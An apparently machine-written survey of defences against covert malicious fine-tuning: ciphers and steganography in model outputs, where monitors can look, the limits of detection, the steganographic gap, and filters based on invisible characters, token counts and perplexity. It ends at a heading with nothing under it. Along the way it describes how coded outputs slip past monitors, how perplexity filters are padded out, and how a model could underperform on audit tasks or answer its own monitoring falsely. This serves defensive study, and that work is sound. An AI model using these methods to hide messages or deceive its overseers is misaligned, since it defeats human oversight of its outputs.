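# Detecting coded and hidden messages in the outputs of covertly fine-tuned language models

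## Learned codes in fine-tuned models and where a monitor can look

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a particular style, subject or task. Companies that keep their models' weights private (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does) offer fine-tuning through an API, where a customer uploads examples and receives a customised version of the model. A customer can misuse this service to teach a model a code in which it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. A filter on the output then receives text that looks like gibberish or harmless prose. Researchers study whether and how such messages can still be detected by a monitor, which is any system that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations for misuse.

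OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the ordinary procedure. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the answers the model ought to give. OpenAI updates the model's weights on these examples and returns an identifier, which the customer uses to send prompts to the new model. (OpenAI is winding this service down and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027.) The customer never holds the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts customers of a fine-tuning API, who can only upload data and observe outputs, with attackers who can edit a model's weights directly. The provider therefore handles all of the customer's training data, prompts and outputs, which gives it several chances to notice misuse.

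The provider needs those chances because fine-tuning can undo its safety training. Before release, the provider trains its model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning changes the same weights, using examples the customer picks. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data, as *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) points out. Safety tests on the original model are therefore weak evidence that the customised one is safe.

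Harmful fine-tuning data is fairly easy to detect when it is in plain language. When Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) uploaded such a dataset to OpenAI's service for *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, the moderation system flagged 99% of the data as harmful and the service rejected the job. The paper also gave the first demonstration of covert malicious fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests in a code while behaving normally in plain language. The researchers tested this on GPT-4 by agreement with OpenAI, and the moderation system let this training data through. The fine-tuned model refused every harmful request in plain English but complied with nearly all of them in code. An unmodified GPT-4, asked to judge the coded answers, flagged 4.2% as harmful.

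Li and colleagues define a backdoor as behaviour that a model shows only when its input meets a trigger condition. By that definition the code is the trigger, so a model can pass an ordinary safety test and still behave dangerously for someone who knows the code.

### Ciphers and steganography

A cipher is a rule that turns a message into text that looks scrambled. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet turns "meet at noon" into "nffu bu oppo". Because the result is obviously not English, the cipher hides what the message says but not that there is a message.

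Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary. For example, "meet at noon" can be hidden in the last words of three sentences: "We still have to find a time to meet. The garden has a table we can sit at. The shade is best around noon." A reader who doesn't know to take the last word of each sentence sees only a note about a garden. The hidden message is called the payload, and researchers often measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A payload can be very small. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) mentions concurrent work in which the choice between two equally harmless phrasings carries a single bit.

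The distinction matters to a monitor because the obvious remedy for ciphers, rejecting all text that is not recognisable English, fails against steganography. Halawi and colleagues, who tried one code of each type, observe that this might stop the scrambled letters but would not stop the ordinary-looking sentences. It would also cause problems for legitimate customers. The harmless fine-tuned models that researchers use for comparison include one trained on protein data and one trained on Kashmiri, and a crude test for unusual text could flag either.

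The codes in these experiments are weak by the standards of cryptography. About 100 characters of scrambled text are enough to break a simple letter-substitution cipher, according to Halawi and colleagues. Yet in 2024 GPT-4, which might have served as a monitor, could not work out either code from 25 examples. A year later Egler and colleagues published a transcript in which their auditing agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, learned the substitution cipher after viewing three training examples. Better models may also help attackers use stronger codes. Halawi and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn their cipher properly. Youstra and colleagues dropped two stronger ciphers from their tests because their 70-billion-parameter model could not produce harmful answers in them, but they expect future models to manage more sophisticated codes. The present evidence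 therefore covers codes simple enough for the models of 2024 to 2026 to learn, and it may not apply to more complex ones.

### Where a monitor can look

A monitor can inspect a fine-tuned model at five places, and what it finds there depends on who operates it.

| Position | What a monitor sees | Who can look |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every example the customer uploaded, before the model changes | The provider, and an auditor who receives the file from the provider |
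| Prompt | The request, before the model answers it | The provider, and a business that runs the model for its own users |
| Output text | The answer, as scrambled letters or ordinary prose | The provider and everyone who receives the answer |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes a text | Only someone who runs the model's weights |
| Answers to test questions | The model's behaviour on inputs that the defender chose | Anyone whom the provider lets query the model |

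A provider can monitor at more than one of these positions. Microsoft, for example, screens uploaded data and then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

The training data offers the earliest warning, and it gives a monitor a lot of text to examine at once. Individual examples reveal little if each is either harmless or unreadable, but the whole file may show how the code works and can also show what it is for. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with a model that had already learned a code and harmful training data written in that code. They searched for the standing instruction that would make the model most likely to produce the data, reasoning that this instruction would summarise in plain words what the data would teach. They tried four codes on two models, with four runs for each combination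 of code and model. For every combination, at least one run produced an instruction that called for harm or referred to it. When they repeated the search with the original model, which had never learned the code, they got generic instructions in all but one case.

That is encouraging for the provider, but the control changed the model and kept the harmful data, so it does not measure how often the method would flag a customer whose coded data was innocent. For Google's Gemma, one of the two models, many of the recovered instructions were statements about refusing harmful requests. A defender could treat those as a warning, but they are weaker evidence than an instruction to commit crimes.

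Most content filters check prompts or outputs. A prompt monitor can stop a request before the model processes it. An output monitor can judge the model's response, which may be harmless even if the request was not. Both have only the text of the exchange as evidence, and a short steganographic message provides very little. Even so, the output is usually all that outsiders can inspect, such as a company that receives text from someone else's model.

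A monitor can look for coded requests in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, because the model has to interpret a request in order to answer it. Halawi and colleagues argue that if a request is about drugs, something inside the model must represent drugs, however the text is encoded. An activation probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to detect such representations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe worked almost as well on enciphered text as on plain text once the model had learned to decode it, without retraining the probe. Halawi and colleagues could not try probing GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release its weights. Outside auditors also lack this access unless the provider helps.

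A defender can also test the model directly, without waiting for the customer to do something suspicious. A canary query is a test input that the defender plants, knowing in advance how the model should handle it. For example, a safe model should refuse to write a phishing email. A model that was covertly fine-tuned for malicious use will also refuse if the request is in plain English. Egler and colleagues found that several attacked models looked relatively safe on plain test questions but not on questions adapted to the attack, for instance by writing them in the cipher. A useful canary therefore has to be in the customer's own code, which the defender must first learn, most likely from the training data. This is one reason to give an auditor the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model together.

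### Trusted and untrusted monitors

Many monitors are language models that a provider prompts to classify a text as harmful or harmless. A trusted monitor is one that the customer has had no chance to fine-tune. Youstra and colleagues use "untrusted monitor" to mean the fine-tuned model itself, which the provider prompts to classify its own inputs or outputs.

Unfortunately, the monitor that can read the code is the untrusted one, the fine-tuned model itself. When Halawi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 whether its own coded answers were harmful, it flagged 99.2% of them, while unmodified GPT-4 flagged 4.2%. A model that labelled every coded text harmful would score just as well, but their second check tests for this. On coded answers from an earlier version of the model, which complied with only about a quarter of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's classifications agreed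 95% of the time with those of ordinary GPT-4 on the decoded text. The model could evidently read the code and distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

But nobody had trained this model to lie about what it read. The customer chooses the training data, so a customer who expects the provider to question the model could also train it to give reassuring answers or to decline such questions. Halawi and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and warn of a false sense of security. I think the objection is decisive against relying on self-reports alone. A report of harm still gives the provider a reason to investigate, but a report of no harm provides very little reassurance.

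A defender can test an untrusted monitor with canary queries, planting coded text known to be harmful and checking whether the monitor flags it. A failure would be more informative than a success, because a monitor that passes might have recognised the test or might behave differently on subjects the defender did not try.

Trust in this sense depends only on who trained the monitor. A trusted monitor may be unable to read the code, and instructions aimed at it in a customer's text can still mislead it. An activation probe falls between trusted and untrusted monitors. The provider trains the probe and keeps it out of the customer's reach, but the activations it uses come from a model that the customer helped to shape.

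### How to score a monitor

Most monitors score each case, and the provider picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

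When misuse is rare, even a small false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If customers send 100,000 requests and 100 are harmful, the monitor will flag 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. A provider could send those flags to a reviewer, but would hesitate to suspend a customer over a single flag.

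AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers can use it to compare monitors before choosing a threshold, but it can hide differences that matter in practice. When Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent with various sets of tools, two sets had the same AUROC, 0.811, but at a false positive rate of 1% the agent's detection rate was 4.2% with one and 56.2% with the other.

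The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because Egler and colleagues score audits of whole fine-tuned models, whereas Youstra and colleagues score individual prompts. A monitor that misses half of all harmful messages may still catch a customer who sends many of them, provided its misses are not all of the same kind. If a monitor misses half of all harmful models, the customers behind the missed models can carry on.

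### Reading, flagging and destroying a message

A provider may want to read a hidden message, flag it without reading it, or destroy it. These aims require different amounts of knowledge, and success at one does not imply success at another.

Reading a coded message means recovering its payload, such as turning "nffu bu oppo" back into "meet at noon". This gives the provider the best evidence, because a reviewer can see what the customer asked for and what the model answered. It requires either the code or a model that has learned the code and reports it honestly.

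A monitor can flag a message without decoding it. It may detect that the text is statistically unusual, or a probe may find signs of harm in the model's activations. The first kind of flag shows only that the text might be in code, which a customer may have innocent reasons to use. The second bears directly on harm, but the provider still lacks the decoded text. Either flag can justify a closer look and may be enough to block a single answer.

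A paraphrasing defence can destroy a hidden message without anyone suspecting that there is one, because a trusted model rewords every output before the customer receives it. The note about the garden might come out as "We should get together some time. There is a table in the garden, and it is shadiest in the middle of the day." It still makes sense, but the last words no longer spell out an appointment. However, the provider never learns that there was a message, so it has no grounds for acting against the sender. The method is also harder to apply to ciphers, since a model cannot faithfully reword a text it cannot read. It can only copy "nffu bu oppo", garble it or refuse to pass it on.

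## What theory says about finding hidden messages

Theory can set limits on what any monitor could learn from a text. It shows how often even an ideal monitor must miss a hidden message, and how fast evidence builds up as the sender keeps writing. Much of this work is older than today's language models and concerns messages hidden in digital images, but the statistics also apply to text.

### A statistical definition of hiding

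Researchers often explain steganography with a story by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a secret message, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. The provider of a fine-tuning API is in the warden's position.

The story has had a standard statistical form since 1998, when a first version of *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) appeared. Let C be the probability distribution of the letters that the prisoners would write with nothing to hide, and S the distribution of their letters with hidden messages. If C and S are close, the warden cannot reliably tell which of them a letter came from. Cachin measures how far apart they are by the KL divergence:

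D(C‖S) = sum over all texts x of C(x) · log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The logarithm is the evidence, in bits, that a text is ordinary, and the sum averages that evidence over ordinary texts. For example, suppose each letter contains either "big" or "large". "Large" appears in 50% of ordinary letters and 60% of letters with a message, and there is no other difference. The divergence is then about 0.03 bits per letter. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

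The divergence limits every possible monitor, because a verdict is computed from the text and no computation can increase the divergence. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of hidden messages that the monitor misses, then

α · log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) · log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

With no false positives, this simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−ε). At a divergence of 0.1 bits, a monitor with no false positives must therefore miss at least 93% of hidden messages. With a false positive rate of 1%, it can detect at most about 10% of them. These limits hold even for a monitor that knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power, and real monitors do worse.

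The definition depends heavily on what counts as ordinary. A one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length to produce what looks like random bits. If the prisoners' ordinary letters were random bits, the pad would be perfectly secure under this definition. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send such letters. A provider can likewise refuse to serve scrambled text.

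### How evidence adds up

A sender who can safely hide a message in one letter may be caught after hiding messages in a hundred. If the letters are independent, their divergences add up. At 0.1 bits per letter, ten letters have a total divergence of 1 bit, and a hundred have 10 bits. The highest possible detection rate without false positives is then 7% for one letter, 50% for ten and 99.9% for a hundred.

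These figures are upper limits, but a monitor that knows both distributions can come close to them given enough letters. Stein's lemma shows that, for a fixed false positive rate, the best test's miss rate falls exponentially with the number of letters, at a rate equal to the divergence per letter. In the example of "big" and "large", one letter provides almost no evidence. Over 500 letters, an innocent writer will use "large" about 250 times and a writer with hidden messages about 300 times. A monitor that flags any count above 275 will wrongly flag about 1% of innocent writers and miss about 1% of those with hidden messages.

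A sender can respond by hiding less in each letter. When the changes are small, the divergence grows with the square of the change. For example, using "large" 55% of the time instead of 60% halves the shift but cuts the evidence to a quarter. To keep the total evidence constant over n letters, the sender has to shrink the change in each letter in proportion to 1/√n, so the total payload can grow only in proportion to √n. With four times as many letters, the sender can safely hide only twice as much. This is the square root law, which *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, states for every scheme whose divergence is above zero. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, found the same growth for messages spread over a batch of images, but also found that using the whole batch is often not the sender's best choice. A monitor therefore should not assume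 that every item contributes evidence.

It is unclear how far the law applies to language models. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) says the law should be taken "with a pinch of salt", because under other assumptions the safe payload grows in proportion to n. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes one result of this kind to the sender's ability to write the cover text as well as alter it. A language model has the same ability, since it writes its own text.

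With perfect security, evidence never accumulates, because each letter adds zero divergence. The sender can still transmit hidden information, and *Perfectly Secure Steganography* derives formulas for how much. A customer of a fine-tuning API would have difficulty reaching perfect security, because they can't pick the model's words one by one and can only train it to approximate a code. The approximation should leave some statistical trace that can be detected if the monitor knows what to compare the outputs with.

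### The missing baseline

The monitor does not know what a fine-tuned model's ordinary text would look like. Customers fine-tune a model to change its output, so even harmless fine-tuning shifts the distribution of its text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) argues that this undermines the standard methods of detecting steganography, which look for such a shift.

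The provider can measure how far the customer's model has moved from the original model. To find a hidden message, it would need to know how far the customer's model is from the one that an honest customer with the same business would have made, and nobody has made that model. If a law firm's harmless fine-tuning moves the model by 0.5 bits per token (a word or part of a word), and a customer who uses a code sparingly moves it by 0.1 bits, a threshold on the distance from the original would flag the law firm first. The provider can't correct for this by subtracting a normal amount of drift, because these distances are KL divergences, which do not add and subtract like distances on a map.

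Image researchers face a milder version of this problem. Lubenko and Ker (2012), in *Going from small to large data in steganalysis*, note that a detector trained on images from one source can do worse on images from another. Image researchers could respond by collecting more images. A provider could similarly fine-tune reference models on harmless data that resembles the customer's, and use them as a baseline. But the provider would have to judge how close the resemblance was, and a reference model trained on the customer's own file would learn the code too.

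### How small the shift can be

Westphal and colleagues also calculate how little a model must change to carry a hidden message. They study models that leak a secret from the prompt through their choice of words. This misuse differs from answering harmful requests in code, but the same calculation applies.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the provider's system always outputs the most probable one. To send a payload, the customer's model must sometimes output a different token than it would have before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has to make that token the most probable. If each token encodes one of n equally likely values, it carries log₂ n bits of the payload.

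The smallest change that achieves this is a tie. The needed token rises and the tokens above it fall until they meet at r, the geometric mean of their original probabilities. The other tokens keep their original values. If Z is the new total, dividing everything by Z makes the probabilities sum to one again, and the divergence comes out as ln(1/Z). The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat, which is about 1.44 bits. One time in n the needed token is already at the top and nothing has to change, so the average divergence is at least

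(n − 1)/n · average of ln(1/Z)

In Westphal and colleagues' example, the original model assigns 0.5 to its top token, 0.3 to the runner-up, which the payload needs, and 0.2 to the other tokens combined. The two leading tokens are each given a weight of √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.387, so Z = 2 × 0.387 + 0.2 ≈ 0.974 and ln(1/Z) ≈ 0.026 nats. With n = 1,024, the factor (n − 1)/n makes almost no difference. The model would apparently hide ten bits in every token with a shift of only 0.026 nats, which the paper describes as much lower than fine-tuning normally causes.

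The example assumes that the needed token is always the runner-up. That cannot hold at ten bits per token. Of the 1,024 equally likely values, one needs the top token and at most one needs the runner-up. The other 1,022 need tokens from the remaining 0.2, which leaves them an average probability of at most 0.0002 each. The same formula gives much larger shifts for less likely tokens:

| Original probability of the needed token | Smallest possible divergence |
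|---|---|
| 0.3 (the runner-up) | 0.026 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.17 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.63 nats |
| 0.001 | 1.03 nats |

The last three rows keep the leading tokens at 0.5 and 0.3 and assume the remaining probability is spread thinly. If the needed token has probability 0.001, all three tokens take the same value, the cube root of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.053. Z is then about 0.36, and the shift is forty times that in the published example. If the 1,022 less likely tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally, the average shift over all 1,024 values is about 1.23 nats.

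The theorem still holds because it averages over whatever tokens the payload needs. The example is more realistic for slower codes. At one bit per token, the most likely token is the right one half the time, and the second most likely may well work the rest of the time, in which case the average is about 0.013 nats. The calculation therefore supports the claim that a slow code can be nearly invisible in the KL divergence, but not the same claim about a code with ten bits per token.

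Westphal and colleagues prove a similar bound for perplexity, measuring the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the original model's top choice. If the payload needs a different token, the best compromise is to give each of the two a probability of one half, for a perplexity of 2. Averaging in the cases where nothing has to change gives a minimum of 2^((n−1)/n), where n is the number of values each token can encode. This minimum is 1.41 for one bit per token and just under 2 for ten, and it never exceeds 2 for any payload size.

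A text filter normally uses a different perplexity from the theorem's, one that measures how unlikely the text from the customer's model is under the original model. By that measure, a token that the original model gave a probability of 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000. A payload that often forced such tokens would be conspicuous, even though the theorem's minimum stays below 2.

### What a lower bound can prove

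A lower bound sets a minimum on the trace that any code must leave. A high bound would help the defender, because every code would have to leave a large trace. A low bound is weaker evidence for the attacker, because it does not show that any real model comes near the minimum. At the minimum, the needed token is only tied for most likely, so a provider that samples tokens according to their probabilities would often output the wrong one. The models that Westphal and colleagues trained hid one bit per token, and the most reliable of them got a whole 32-bit payload right in 78% of tests. The models' KL divergence and perplexity rose noticeably, though Westphal and colleagues judge the rise typical of heavy fine-tuning.

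A small divergence per token can still add up to strong evidence. Over 500 tokens, about a page of text, 0.026 nats per token adds up to 13 nats. At 13 nats, Cachin's bound would allow a monitor with no false positives to have a miss rate as low as a few in a million. (The bound uses the divergence in the opposite direction, but the two are nearly equal here.) If the monitor knew the correct baseline, it could in principle catch even the idealised code from a single page. Without that baseline, the code can escape because the monitor cannot tell whether the divergence comes from a hidden message or from legal jargon.

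The bounds therefore count against tests that measure how much a model or its text differs from the original, but they do not rule out tests for something more specific than overall difference. Westphal and colleagues draw the same conclusion and turn to probes on the model's activations.

### Judging samples alone or together

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences which judge each training example or output separately have a basic limit, because every sample can be individually harmless. They recommend research on defences that examine many samples together.

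A monitor can pool many samples, but this does not always help. *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) describes the usual method for images, which is to score each item with a single-item detector and then combine the scores. This works if every score contains a little evidence, like the count of "large" in 500 letters. If the scores have the same distribution with and without a message, adding them up provides no evidence.

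The evidence may lie in how samples relate to one another. Suppose a model writes "big" in half its answers and "large" in the other half, exactly as a model with no hidden message would, but its choice depends on the answer to a hidden question. Neither the individual answers nor the overall count is suspicious. The pattern appears only when the monitor compares the word choices with the prompts. To do that, the monitor has to suspect that this pair of words matters and have some idea of what the choice might depend on. A monitor that checks thousands of words against thousands of possible explanations will also find many coincidences.

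Hu and colleagues searched for an instruction that would explain a whole training file. This approach avoids guessing the pattern in advance, but their search depended on a model that had already learned the code.

The provider must also decide whether to pool outputs by model or by customer. Pooling by model keeps differences between models from affecting the comparison, because a single set of weights produced all the text. Pooling by customer also catches someone who spreads messages over several models, but it mixes text from different legitimate uses, and a customer with several accounts can still split the evidence among them.

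Pooling evidence by user can work for images. Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, examined up to 4,000 users of a social networking site, each sending up to 200 images. They looked for the user whose images differed most from those of similar users, and could pick out, from thousands of users, one who was hiding moderate payloads. The other users serve as the baseline, so the method does not need a fixed one.

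Looking for outliers among users is attractive for a provider with thousands of customers, but innocent users also differ from one another. *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (Ker and Pevny, 2014) lists this natural variation among the main difficulties of the approach. The problem is likely to be worse for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model unlike the others. A model trained on protein data, for example, would be an outlier in almost any collection. *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* (Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas, 2025) points out that false alarms also become more serious as the number of users grows.

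Pooling samples therefore only partly overcomes the limit on judging them one at a time. It strengthens a weak signal when the monitor knows what to measure and has similar customers to compare against. A short payload, such as the two bits needed to answer a four-option question, may also be sent in full before the monitor has gathered enough evidence.

### The steganographic gap

A monitor could do without a baseline of normal text by examining what a text enables its readers to do. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define hidden information as information that helps a reader who knows the code more than one who does not. They developed the idea mainly for the reasoning that language models write down before they answer, where nobody can say what normal text looks like.

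Their definition involves two readers. The Receiver knows the code. The Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. An auditor gives both of them a task with a known correct answer and scores their decisions, for example by accuracy. Let U be the best score that a reader can achieve. The information that a reader can use in a text Z is the improvement that Z brings:

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

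The steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

gap = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I(Receiver). When the gap is positive, the normalised gap is the fraction of the Receiver's usable information that the Sentinel cannot use.

Suppose the task is to work out whether the meetings proposed in a series of notes about gardens are at noon or midnight, and each is equally likely. Without the notes, the Receiver and the Sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With them, the Receiver is right 95% of the time and the Sentinel 59%. The notes improve the Receiver's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 9, so the gap is 36 points and the normalised gap is 36/45 = 0.8. This means the Sentinel can extract only a fifth as much information from the notes as the Receiver can.

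The normalised gap depends on the choice of Sentinel. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of coin flips using code words for heads and tails, and its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. For the same kind of text, the gap was 0.92 with a Sentinel that had none of the code words, but only 0.29 with one that had half of them. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, and the gap grew during training. It was smaller with Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because models of the same family read the cipher in similar ways. For a provider, this suggests that the original version of a customer's fine-tuned model may read its code better than a more capable model from another family.

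The result also depends on the task. When Anwar and colleagues applied a letter-substitution cipher to worked solutions of mathematical problems, the gap for predicting the answer was close to zero, because the cipher left the digits readable. The gap for spotting remarks in the same text about being tested rose sharply with the share of words in cipher. Information that any capable reader can pick up does not count as hidden. In a test with loan applications, a model conveyed its decisions through the tone of its summaries, but an ordinary model could read that tone just as well, so there was no positive gap.

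Cachin's definition is a special case of this one. If the task is to decide whether a text contains a message, and the Receiver can always tell, the normalised gap equals one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without messages. That distance is the largest difference between detection rate and false positive rate that any monitor can achieve. A perfectly secure code has a gap of 1 on this task. The broader definition is useful when the auditor chooses another task, because a text that is statistically indistinguishable from one without a message may still improve the Receiver's decisions, and the auditor can observe that improvement.

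### Where the gap does not apply

Anwar and colleagues name three conditions for using their measure. The auditor must be able to intercept the text and show it to both readers, test the readers' decisions safely, and see the message's effect during the test. A message that someone acts on only months later produces no gap between the readers during the test. The auditor also needs a task with known answers.

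The paper proves that for any finite list of tasks, there is a possible payload that leaves a gap of zero on every one. Adding tasks can reduce the number of payloads that go undetected, but not to zero. A payload can also go undetected if it is useful only when combined with a fact that the auditor left out of the test. A hidden mark that identifies which company's model wrote a text, for example, has no effect on most decisions, so the gap would not reveal it even where a statistical test might.

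A positive gap does not prove that anyone hid anything. In one of the paper's examples, the text is only a noisy clue. A competent Receiver guesses right 69% of the time, while a poor Sentinel ignores the clue and stays at 50%, so there is a 19-point gap without any code. Harmless fine-tuning could have the same effect. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri will read Kashmiri better than the original model does, so an auditor who used the original as the Sentinel would find a gap. This is another form of the baseline problem, and the auditor can reduce it by choosing tasks that concern harm and by trying several capable Sentinels.

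For covert malicious fine-tuning, the Receiver is the hardest requirement to meet, because the customer decodes the answers and the provider cannot test the customer. The fine-tuned model can stand in if it can read its own code, as the GPT-4 model of Halawi and colleagues could. But a model may be able to write a code it cannot read. In the loan experiment, the model learned to vary its summaries with the applicant's nationality but could not recover the nationality from them. A model could also deliberately do badly on the auditor's task, which would lower the Receiver's score and close the gap with the Sentinel's. Anwar and colleagues suggest hiding the Sentinel's identity or using several Sentinels, so that the model cannot tell how badly it needs to do.

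## Tests on the output text: filters, entropy, perplexity and trained decoders

Anyone who receives a model's output can test the text without knowing the code or having the model's weights. The simplest tests count characters and take almost no computation. More complex tests are designed to measure how predictable the text is or to recover the message.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. Some determine which letters software joins or which direction a line runs. A text can contain hundreds of them and look normal on a screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories left no visible trace when tested in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file.

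A program can easily find a message hidden in such characters, because ordinary English contains almost none. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) ran a scanner on 160 answers from language models and on copies that contained an invisible message. The scanner flagged every copy and none of the originals. Deleting the characters destroyed the messages without changing the visible text.

Deletion should work equally well on the output of a model that a customer has taught to write this way, because the whole message is in the invisible characters. A provider could instead apply a frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely the more often the model has already used it. This should disrupt a long message, because the message has to repeat a few rare characters many times. A filter for harmful content is no substitute, since a text classifier in *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026)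 classified every such exchange as safe.

Both remedies damage some legitimate text. Persian uses an invisible character to keep parts of a word from joining, and several Indian scripts use similar characters to select the right letter shapes. Many emoji, such as those for families, consist of simpler emoji with invisible joiners between them. The "Format" category includes a visible Arabic number sign, and "Control" includes tabs and line breaks, so a filter can't delete every character in both categories. It could allow each character only where its script needs it, but that would leave a little room for a hidden message in those scripts. A frequency penalty on all tokens would also distort text in which repetition is normal, such as tables and code.

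### Characters per token

Counting tokens takes little computation and can reveal ciphers that use visible characters. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a language model, represents common strings, such as whole English words, as single tokens and splits unfamiliar strings into short pieces. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a cipher shifts every letter by three places, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

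Zychlinski and Kainan tested this measure on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, including shifted letters, reversed text and Base64, a standard way of writing computer files as letters and digits. With a threshold between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, they distinguished original prompts from disguised ones with more than 99% accuracy. The method worked on fragments of only about three tokens, so a monitor can slide a small window along a text to find a scrambled passage inside ordinary prose. The test is as easy to apply to outputs as to prompts.

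The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, all of which were in English. Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, which makes them hard to distinguish from enciphered English. A second tokenizer, trained almost entirely on English, can identify such scripts and exempt them. However, Zychlinski and Kainan did not test ciphers applied to Chinese or Arabic, so the exemption might let enciphered text in those languages through. The measure also misses any code made of ordinary words. For example, the note about the garden, which hides "meet at noon" in the last words of its sentences, has a normal number of characters per token.

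### Letter entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how unpredictable the symbols in a text are on average. If each letter x makes up a share p(x) of the text, the single-letter entropy is

H = sum over all letters x of p(x) · log₂ [1 / p(x)]

English has an entropy of about 4.2 bits per letter. If all 26 letters were equally common, the entropy would be log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Given enough text, a monitor can use this difference to recognise random letters.

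Entropy doesn't help detect a cipher that replaces each letter with another, because the set of letter frequencies stays the same. For example, shifting each letter forward by one turns "meet at noon" into "nffu bu oppo". In both phrases, four letters appear twice and two appear once, so both have an entropy of 2.52 bits per letter.

Perplexity does change, because it compares the text with what a model expects. If the model gives each symbol a probability q, the perplexity is 2 raised to the average of log₂(1/q). The effect shows up even with a very crude model that knows only how common each letter is in English:

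| Text | Single-letter entropy | Perplexity under the crude model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 4.2 bits | 18 |
| English with a few synonyms swapped | about 4.2 bits | about 18 |
| English with every letter shifted by one | 4.2 bits | 44 |
| Random letters | 4.7 bits | 48 |

Shifting the letters raises the average surprise from 4.2 to about 5.5 bits per letter, so each letter adds about 1.3 bits of evidence that the text is not ordinary English. A few dozen letters are plenty to detect the shift. The crude model would not detect reversed text, which has the same letters in the same proportions, but a model that takes letter order into account would.

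Real perplexity filters use a language model, which predicts each token from those before it. Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate enciphered prompts from English ones with any of three small models. A likely reason is that perplexity is an average per token, and a disguised text often consists of many short tokens that are individually easy to guess. Text in binary code contains only zeros and ones, so a model rarely gives the next digit a very low probability. A monitor can correct for this by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. In the 613-character example, the cipher more than doubles the number of tokens, so it would more than double the surprise per character even if the average surprise per token stayed the same. Zychlinski and Kainan got a clear separation when they combined perplexity with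 characters per token.

Predictable formatting can also hide scrambled text from a perplexity filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines websites that feed machine-generated nonsense to web crawlers. In one collection, 68.1% of pages passed the filter with their HTML tags in place, because the tags lowered the average perplexity. Only 1.2% passed without them. A monitor should therefore strip formatting before it scores an output, or score the text in short windows.

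### Why fluent messages pass

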